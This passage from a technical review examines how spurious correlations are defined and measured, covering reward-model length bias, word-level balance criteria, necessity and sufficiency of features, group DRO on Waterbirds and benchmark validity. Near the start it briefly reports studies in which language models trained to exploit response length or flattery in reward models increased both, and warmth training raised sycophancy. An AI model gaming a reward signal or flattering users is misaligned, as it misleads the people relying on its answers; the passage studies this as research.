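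To reduce the effect of length, Wang and colleagues grouped answers by length and penalised differences in reward between the groups. Stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues note that an exact counterfactual would be hard to produce, since it is unclear how to turn a response of length 100 into the same response at length 50. *CoLD* (2025) deals with models that score individual steps in a mathematical solution. It lets the model fit the biased training labels, then subtracts an estimate of the effect of length from the model's scores on new solutions.

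All of these length methods require someone to name the cue first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that nobody can anticipate every cue a language model might exploit. They divide the reward model's internal representation into two parts, train the first to predict people's preferences, and discourage the second from containing information about those preferences. They compute the reward from the first part alone.

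Yang and colleagues report that this makes rewards less sensitive to length and flattery. But the training objective separates what predicts preferences from what does not, so if length predicts preferences in the training data, the objective favors keeping length in the part that determines the reward. The method doesn't use an analyst's judgment about which cues shouldn't matter, and it is not clear what replaces that judgment.

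It is also hard to decide whether to treat length as $Z$, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate for this reason. It cites evidence that an unmodified reward model's reward rises little with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, the association is not purely spurious, so a reward model that is fully invariant to length would have to ignore useful detail whenever length affects that detail.

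Removing one cue can also affect another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which training a language model to exploit only length or only flattery increased the other as well. But the two don't always increase together. In another experiment, training a model to sound warmer made it more sycophantic but shortened its average response from 877 to 734 characters.

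## Restaurant sentences and words that predict the label

Instead of naming cues in advance, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, treat every word as suspect. In a language understanding task, they argue, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. A dataset has no such correlations if, for every word $i$ and every label $y$,

$$P(Y=y \mid X_i=1) = \frac{1}{k}$$

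where $X_i=1$ means that the text contains the word and $k$ is the number of labels. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*.

Gardner and colleagues argue that context can always reverse what a word contributes. "Amazing" usually praises a film, but not in "far from amazing" or in a sarcastic review, so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the word is more common in positive reviews and that this correlation is useful to a system built only to classify reviews. They object to the correlation in data meant to test or teach understanding, because a model could score well without working out how the words combine.

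This criterion is closest to a target-relative definition, with an imagined target in which every word is balanced across labels. It is much broader than the causal definition, which would not count "amazing" as spurious, because replacing it with "awful" changes a review's sentiment. The argument for the criterion doesn't fully support it. If context can reverse any word, no word settles the label by itself, but the criterion also requires reversals to be common enough to cancel out the word's usual meaning exactly.

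### Finding the unbalanced words

To explain why real datasets don't meet the criterion, Gardner and colleagues model people's habits as rejection. Suppose there are two labels and "amazing" is equally common with both. Whenever a negative text with the word comes up, the person collecting the data discards it with probability $r$ and takes another. For every positive text with the word, $1-r$ negative ones remain, so the positive share rises to

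$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r=0.5$, for example, the expected share is 67%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but makes it easier to distinguish from chance.

Their statistical test relies on this. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of them with a given label, and $p_0$ is the balanced share, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

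They applied the test to SNLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, and corrected for testing 28,000 words. With this correction, a word that occurs 100 times counts as unbalanced if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, and 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times. The test flagged many words that earlier analyses had missed because those analyses looked for words with extreme label shares. "For" and "to" had the strongest statistical link to the neutral label.

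Gardner and colleagues tested whether such words influence a model by training the language model ALBERT on SNLI and giving it single-word inputs. For each label, the model's average probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. They acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

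*ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about mental states, used the test to compare datasets. It reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are significantly associated with right or wrong answers, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three other benchmarks. However, it counts every word with $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96, and about 5% of common words would pass that threshold by chance, so these percentages are little evidence of a problem in any of the four benchmarks.

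### Pizza, sushi and negated verbs

Eisenstein examined the single-word criterion in a small artificial language of restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "The pizza wasn't disappointing". By construction, the verb phrase and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect.

The grammar first chooses the food and the sentiment. A parameter $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 controls how closely they are linked.

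| Food and sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 |

With $\alpha=0.6$, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes the sentiment. The word "pizza" therefore helps predict the sentiment without affecting it, which makes it spurious in the causal sense.

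For a positive sentence, the grammar then generates "was great" with probability $\beta_+$ and "wasn't disappointing" otherwise. For a negative sentence, it generates "was disappointing" with probability $\beta_-$ and "wasn't great" otherwise. The table shows what share of the sentences containing each word are positive.

| β₊ | β₋ | "was" | "wasn't" | "great" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
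| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

When both values are 0.9, the adjective predicts the sentiment but the verb does not. When both are 0.5, neither word predicts it. Yet in every row, changing "was" to "wasn't" or "great" to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment, so a word can have a causal effect on the sentiment without being informative about it.

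Every word meets the single-word criterion only if $\alpha=0$ and both $\beta$ values are 0.5. This requires half of all praise to take the form "wasn't disappointing" and half of all complaints to take the form "wasn't great". A larger grammar adds more conditions, so Eisenstein expects full balance to be vanishingly rare. Gardner and colleagues blame human bias for the imbalance, but here it can arise simply because people prefer "was great" to "wasn't disappointing". The last row of the table would fit writers who soften their criticism.

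If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and both $\beta$ values are 0.9, "pizza" predicts praise 80% of the time and "great" 90% of the time. These figures alone don't show that only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. We also have to know that the food doesn't determine the sentiment, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without such domain knowledge. We don't need a causal model of the whole language, however. For the stress test that swaps actors' names, we only need to know that the names don't determine the sentiment.

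Data from several environments could replace some of this knowledge. On a second website where $\alpha$ is −0.6, only 20% of the pizza sentences would be positive, so "pizza" would be spurious in the stability sense. But if the $\beta$ values also differed between the websites, "great" would be spurious too. Only the combination of verb and adjective has the same meaning everywhere. Eisenstein argues that an expression's frequency is more likely to change between settings than its meaning.

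His example also gives no reason to distrust "wasn't" more than "great", since both affect the sentiment and either can be informative. Yet negation is one of the best-known spurious cues in datasets of sentence pairs.

### Too little balance and too much

Balancing every word would still leave pairs of words that predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model can fit these data by memorising the pairs, but it will misjudge "not very good" because that text contains "very good". *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) trains simple classifiers to predict benchmark answers from word pairs as well as single words.

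If single words are spurious because context can reverse their meaning, the same argument applies to pairs of words and longer phrases. But balancing longer and longer phrases eventually removes what the model is supposed to learn. In the restaurant language, balancing the pair "wasn't great" would mean wrongly labelling half the sentences that contain it as positive.

Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 if its two inputs differ. Only the pair predicts the output, as in the coin-toss example. They balance the pairs by adding copies with an extra symbol and the opposite output. They write that this would prevent any model from learning the function. That is a little too strong, because the pair and the extra symbol together still determine the output. But if we balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, there is nothing left to learn.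 Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the signal.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults fail in some contexts, just as "amazing" does, but a model without them would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults, however. They also accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise.

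Defaults can make a model overconfident when the text doesn't settle the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment model a sentence saying only that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film differed from what they had expected. The model labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. This is a single example, but it supports their suggestion that models should be able to abstain or ask for more information.

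Another way to balance data is to edit existing texts. Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that small edits remove the imbalance if they change the label half the time. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions was significantly unbalanced. Edits to IMDb film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as unbalanced as the originals.

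The film edits failed by the single-word criterion. But suppose we edit the restaurant reviews in the same way, pairing every "The pizza was great" with "The pizza was disappointing", and keep both versions. Exactly half of the pizza sentences are then positive, so "pizza" no longer predicts the label, but "great" still predicts praise. The edits remove only the correlation that is spurious in the causal sense.

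### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, propose a finer definition that treats "pizza" and "wasn't" differently. Let $Y(X_i=x_i)$ be the label that a text would have had if feature $X_i$ had been $x_i$ and the rest had stayed the same. The *probability of necessity* (PN) and the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) of the feature for label $y$ are

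$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

PN is how often replacing the feature would change the label, among texts that have both. PS is how often adding the feature would produce the label, among texts that have neither. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as $1-\mathrm{PS}$.

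A spurious feature with low PN, such as a director's name in a film review, is irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore it. A spurious feature with high PN helps determine the label but isn't enough by itself, so a model should use it together with its context. Joshi and colleagues put negation in the high-PN group, along with word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence of a pair that also occur in the first.

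They estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 sampled examples and labelling the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The sample is small, but the gap between punctuation and the other two is large. They give no estimates of PS.

The restaurant language shows why PS may not work as intended. Negating the verb makes any positive sentence with "was" negative and any negative one positive, so the PS of "wasn't" is 1 for both labels. By the definition, "wasn't" is not spurious for either label, even though the word alone may not indicate the sentiment. This happens because PS leaves out texts that already have label $y$. When $y$ is negative, for example, it leaves out the negative sentences that "wasn't" would make positive. PS can be lower in sentence-pair data with three labels, because negating one of two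 unrelated sentences leaves them unrelated.

The distinction also affects how we should interpret tests of models. Ravuru and Srivastava list overlap and negation among the spurious features of MNLI. Removing the overlap patterns reduced the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. If overlap is necessary, a good model should often change its answer when the overlap disappears. The drop is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the rewrites kept the meaning.

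Testing a model on new pairs in which overlap is misleading can also test it on unfamiliar grammar. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, which may explain some of the errors.

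### What debiasing does to each kind

To compare irrelevant and necessary features, Joshi and colleagues planted "!!" in a quarter of the MNLI examples and made 90% of those neutral. They then balanced the labels and trained RoBERTa only on examples with "!!". The model performed similarly on examples with and without "!!".

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with word overlap. Models trained on balanced high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailment pairs, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. They suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require knowing a synonym, such as "entire" for "whole", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

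They also removed each feature from the network's internal representation. Removing overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, but removing the punctuation had little effect on accuracy.

Balancing the data does not necessarily remove a feature from the representation. The next table shows how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature after ordinary training and after three debiasing methods. Higher scores mean the feature was easier to recover.

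| Training method | Negation | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the labels | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |

After debiasing, negation and overlap were about as easy to recover as before, or slightly easier. Joshi and colleagues write that the punctuation became harder to recover, but only subsampling made a large difference, and debiased focal loss made the punctuation slightly easier to recover.

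This comparison also has a confounder, because "!!" is a fixed string in a fixed place, while overlap depends on both sentences. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem in a synthetic experiment that used the same feature, the presence of the symbol 2 in a sequence, in two tasks. In the first task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched. In the second, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. As the correlation between the feature and the label was weakened, the feature became harder to recover in the first task but stayed easy to recover in the second. This is better evidence that networks keep a feature needed to determine the label, even if it no longer predicts the label by itself.

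### Representations that are necessary and sufficient

In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2024) apply the same two probabilities to the features a network extracts from its input. Joshi and colleagues built on a 2021 version of this work. A representation is *non-spurious* if it has a high PS. Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog leads annotators to label it "dog", while adding grass does not. A representation is *efficient* if it has a high PN. "Dog face and four legs" is inefficient, because a dog with a leg missing from the picture is still a dog. So in their account, a feature can have a low PN because part of it is redundant, as well as because it is irrelevant.

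To require both properties, Wang and Jordan use the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\ Y(Z=z) = y\big)$$

This is the probability that the label would be $y$ with the feature and something else without it. In practice, they work with a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{PNS} \ge P(Y=y \mid do(Z=z)) - P(Y=y \mid do(Z \neq z))$$

In the restaurant language with both $\beta$ values at 0.9, changing only one word of a sentence gives the following values.

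| Word and label | PN | PS | PNS | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza", positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "great", positive | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "wasn't", negative | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unlike PS, PNS distinguishes "great" from "wasn't". But the lower bound for "wasn't" is zero, the same as for "pizza", because negating the verb makes a sentence negative as often as it makes it positive. Wang and Jordan's training method, CAUSAL-REP, solves this in principle by scoring each feature with the others held fixed. However, their text experiments represent a review by its word counts, which don't record what a "not" applies to.

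The probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) also depend on the population. A dog's face is necessary for the label "dog" if the pictures without one contain no dogs, but not if they mostly show dogs looking away, because annotators will still label those "dog". Wang and Jordan therefore warn that a representation with high PN and PS in one dataset may not predict well in another.

In a test of CAUSAL-REP, the words "as", "also", "am" and "an" were added to positive reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, relied heavily on these words, and its accuracy fell on test reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP picked out more relevant words and was about as accurate with the added words as without them.

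They also used three existing sentiment datasets, each with an ordinary test set and one designed to penalise reliance on spurious words. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, ordinary test | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary test | Logistic regression, spurious-word test | CAUSAL-REP, spurious-word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9 | 64.5 | 59.1 | 64.2 |
| IMDB-S | 83.6 | 68.2 | 57.0 | 62.1 |
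| Kindle | 85.0 | 61.8 | 46.8 | 57.2 |

CAUSAL-REP gained 5 to 10 percentage points on the spurious-word tests but lost 2 to 23 on the ordinary ones. On Kindle reviews, the loss was more than twice the gain, so the method would be worth using there only if the target resembled the spurious-word test. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) instead applies PNS inside a trained classifier and encourages the last layer to give more weight to features with high PNS scores.

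## Waterbirds and accuracy on the worst group

Whether a method like CAUSAL-REP is worth using depends on the target distribution, which people often don't know in advance. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) avoid naming a target by dividing the data into groups and judging a model by its worst-group accuracy, the measure that Veitch and colleagues used for negation in MNLI.

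The Waterbirds dataset was built to test this approach on images. It consists of birds cut out of photographs in an existing collection and pasted onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The backgrounds are either water (oceans and lakes) or land (forests). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

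| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | about 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

(The two middle counts follow from the total of 4,795 and the 95% rule.) About 85% of training images with a water background show a waterbird, compared with fewer than 2% of those with a land background. In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water, so the background carries no information about the label.

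The background in Waterbirds is spurious in the causal sense if that means "not a cause of the label", because changing it doesn't turn a gull into a landbird. It is not spurious under the "no causal link" reading, because Sagawa and colleagues chose each background according to the label, which makes it an effect of the label, like the colour in Colored MNIST. It is spurious in the stability sense, because its link to the label differs between the training and test sets.

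### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss and $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model more strongly on examples from groups with large weights. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model doesn't use these labels.

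Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with each objective, using different amounts of regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form penalises large parameters, and another stops training early. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Regularization | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
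|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty (0.0001) | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty (1.0) | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Stopping after one pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so they show how the models would do on test data as skewed as the training data.

With the standard penalty, both networks classified every training picture correctly. The loss was close to zero in all four groups, so group DRO had little to improve. With the strong penalty, neither network could fit every training picture. Ordinary training fit the small groups poorly, and its training accuracy on the worst group fell to 36%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

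Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO doesn't improve worst-group test accuracy without stronger regularization. This fits their results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where group DRO and ordinary training (ERM) both scored 41.1% with the standard penalty. But the conclusion is too strong for Waterbirds, where group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM with the standard penalty.

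Networks also memorise small groups more easily than large ones. In the group DRO model with the strong penalty, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. The best setting was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

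Drawing training examples equally often from each group gives much of the benefit of group DRO on Waterbirds. After a wider search over settings, this equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. But it is not a reliable substitute, since on the MNLI groups it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

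### The worst mixture is a single group

Sagawa and colleagues start from a broader aim, which is to do well on every target that mixes the same groups in any proportions. Let $R_g$ be a model's loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ that group's share of the target. The loss on the target is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't be higher than the largest of them:

$$\sum_g q_g R_g \le \max_g R_g$$

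The two sides are equal if the target consists entirely of the worst group. So checking each group once is enough to find the worst of infinitely many mixtures.

Suppose 95% of the birds in the training data are on their usual background, and a model classifies 98% of those birds and 60% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 96.1% on data like the training data, 79% on an even mixture and 60% on the worst mixture, in which no bird is on its usual background.

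Worst-group accuracy is thus a target-relative standard with an adversarial target. The target is whichever mixture of the groups the finished model does worst on, rather than one named in advance, such as a particular hospital. A model with a worst-group accuracy of 90% should get at least 90% on any mixture of the groups. But this guarantee doesn't cover birds on city streets, or a change within a group, such as more pelicans and fewer gulls among the waterbirds on land.

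The worst mixture doesn't fit the earlier target-relative formula well. That formula calls a cue spurious if it adds no information about the label in the target. If the target contains only waterbirds on land, every picture has the same label, so every cue counts as spurious, including the shape of the bird. The worst-group standard works only because the opponent could have picked any other group, so the model has to do well on all of them.

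The coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues show the effect when each combination of label and colour is treated as a group. A rule that follows colour averages 85% in the two training environments, but it gets every red digit with label 0 wrong. A rule that reads every digit correctly gets 75% in each group. No rule based on colour and shape can exceed 75% in every group, because among digits of one colour, doing better than 75% on one label means doing worse than 75% on the other. By the worst-group standard, shape is therefore the better feature, even if the actual target resembles the training data and using shape instead of colour lowers average accuracy by ten points.

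Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that guarding against too many possible targets can make a model overly pessimistic, and they present groups as a way to keep the set of targets realistic. Still, nobody expects a collection containing only waterbirds in forests, so worst-group accuracy is better understood as a lower limit than as a forecast.

### The annotation as a definition

Sagawa and colleagues decide in advance which attribute is spurious, then make a group for each combination of that attribute and the label. The group DRO objective itself contains nothing that marks the background as a bad cue. In effect, an attribute counts as spurious because someone annotated it and used it to define the groups.

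If someone annotated visible webbed feet instead, waterbirds with hidden feet would form their own group. Group DRO would then push the model to recognise waterbirds without seeing their feet. Webbed feet are part of what makes a bird a waterbird, so the same procedure can discourage reliance on a core feature.

Conversely, the score can't show that a model relies on a cue nobody annotated. Suppose every waterbird photograph had a copyright tag, like some of the horse photographs, and no landbird photograph had one. A model that looked only for the tag would be right about every picture in all four groups.

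One reply is that the groups don't have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender. They replaced the gender annotation with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes that they did not consider spurious, such as smiling and wearing glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender annotation and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick is a close stand-in for gender, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the method works for cues nobody has thought of.

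*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that when no group annotations are available, one can pick the trained model with the best worst-class accuracy, which requires only the class labels. Across six datasets, models picked this way had worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points lower than models picked by worst-group accuracy itself, while models picked by overall accuracy were 15.0 points lower.

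The rule should work well when a whole class does badly, but it can miss a failure caused by the background. In the example with accuracies of 98% and 60%, suppose 95% of each class has its usual background. Both classes then have an accuracy of 96.1%, so worst-class accuracy hides the problem as completely as the average does. (Waterbirds itself avoids this difficulty, because half of each class in its validation set is on the unusual background.)

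Researchers can also use software to look for the groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy, which sorts examples by their heatmaps, on a dataset called Follicles. SpRAy's group labels were inaccurate. According to the study, SpRAy had plausibly found a different spurious correlation from the intended one, but checking this would have required annotations for the other cue. Even with correct annotations, some models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test, though the model with the best validation score also did best there.

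### Correlation, rarity and difficulty

A model may also do badly on a group for reasons that have nothing to do with a misleading cue. The group may be rare, or its pictures may be hard to classify. Yang and colleagues separate spurious correlation from two kinds of rarity. They assume that an input consists of core features $x_c$ and an attribute $a$, such as the background, and use Bayes' rule to write

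$$P(y \mid x_c, a) = \frac{P(x_c \mid y)}{P(x_c)} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_c)}{P(a \mid x_c)} \cdot P(y)$$

The second factor shows how the attribute affects the prediction, and the third shows the effect of how common the label is. In the definitions below, $a'$ is another value of the attribute and $y'$ is another label. Each inequality holds in the training data, but its two sides are equal in the test data.

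| Problem | Condition in training |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_c) \gg P(a \mid x_c)$ |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_c) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_c)$ |
| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$ |

Three invented datasets of 1,000 pictures show the difference.

| Dataset | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
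| Attribute imbalance | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 |
| Class imbalance | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 |

Each dataset has two groups of 475 and two of 25. A model might do badly on a group of 25 in any of them, but the background predicts the bird only in the first, so a low worst-group score doesn't show which of the three datasets the model was trained on. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having all three problems. Only 26% of its training pictures have water backgrounds, and 23% show waterbirds.

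Their definition of spurious correlation has the same flaw as the target-relative formula had with the white patches, because the background doesn't count as spurious if a bird's shape already determines its label. In practice, Yang and colleagues leave out the core features and measure how much information the attribute and the label share:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

$I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the attribute and the label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the group sizes in Waterbirds, it is about 0.67.

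Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets. In one experiment, they kept a network's learned features and trained only its final classifier on balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlation and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance, but made no difference for attribute imbalance. A large gain in worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped using a misleading cue, because the dataset's main problem may have been a rare class.

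Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer an explanation of why group size matters. They analyse linear networks trained on data that form clusters. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of the data in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. If the centres are at right angles to each other, the trained network gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

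$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

With centres of length 1 and within-cluster variance $\sigma^2=1$, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.02. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. A small group therefore loses most of its influence only if the examples within clusters vary a lot. The formula applies to linear networks, but Lim and colleagues also examined a small nonlinear network trained on Waterbirds. The features their theory predicts a network will learn fastest focused on the background.

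A model with a high worst-group score can also have low precision, which is the share of its predictions of a given label that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures show waterbirds and the rest show landbirds. A model that correctly classifies 60% of the waterbirds and 99% of the landbirds labels about 40 pictures "waterbird", and 76% of those labels are correct. A model that correctly classifies 90% of each kind has a much better worst-class accuracy, but it labels 140 pictures "waterbird", and only 32% of those labels are correct. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in trained models, where higher worst-group accuracy went with lower worst-case precision (the precision for the label where it is lowest).

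### Disagreement between benchmarks

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results and found that group benchmarks often rank methods differently. This suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure how well a method deals with spurious correlations. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a dataset with 60 classes of object in different settings. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's final classifier, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

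Some of this disagreement may be noise. When Yang and colleagues ran the methods without group annotations, DFR scored highest on both datasets, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. Three other methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on NICO++ with no variation between runs, which suggests that its worst group has only a few test images.

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And the benchmark should agree most with benchmarks on which the spurious cue causes a similar amount of difficulty, which they measure by

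$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{inputs, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{inputs, ordinary model})}$$

The reweighted model gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. If the worst group is simply hard to classify, both models should classify it poorly and $K$ should be near zero. As intended, $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

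The next table shows their results alongside the problems Yang and colleagues list for each dataset. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. A higher agreement score means the benchmark agrees more with others that have a similar $K$.

| Benchmark | Problems listed | *K* | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | all three | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
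| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | attribute and class imbalance | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MNLI | attribute imbalance | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | attributes missing from training | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds passes all three tests. MNLI fails the third, and ImageNetBG, which tests object recognition on changed backgrounds, fails all three. Waterbirds shares the top agreement score with Citybirds, a near copy with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues built as a check. Including Citybirds in the comparison probably raised the Waterbirds score.

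$K$ also doesn't seem to isolate spurious correlation. In the table, CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, has almost the same $K$ as Waterbirds, although Yang and colleagues don't list spurious correlation among CheXpert's problems. Giving more weight to small groups can help a model with a rare class even if no cue misleads it, so $K$ probably measures rarity as well.

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest $K$. They compared this strategy with two ways of averaging over benchmarks, and it gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including one tie. The gains were often small. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.65% to 59.25%. All of these tests require group annotations, so they can't detect when a benchmark's makers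 annotated the wrong attribute.

### Failures that an average hides

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for such failures without group annotations. Earlier research had found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data are usually more accurate on data from elsewhere too, and some researchers concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues define spurious correlations as those that improve accuracy on familiar data and reduce it on new data. A cue therefore counts as spurious if its correlation with the label reverses in the new data, as colour's does in the Colored MNIST test.

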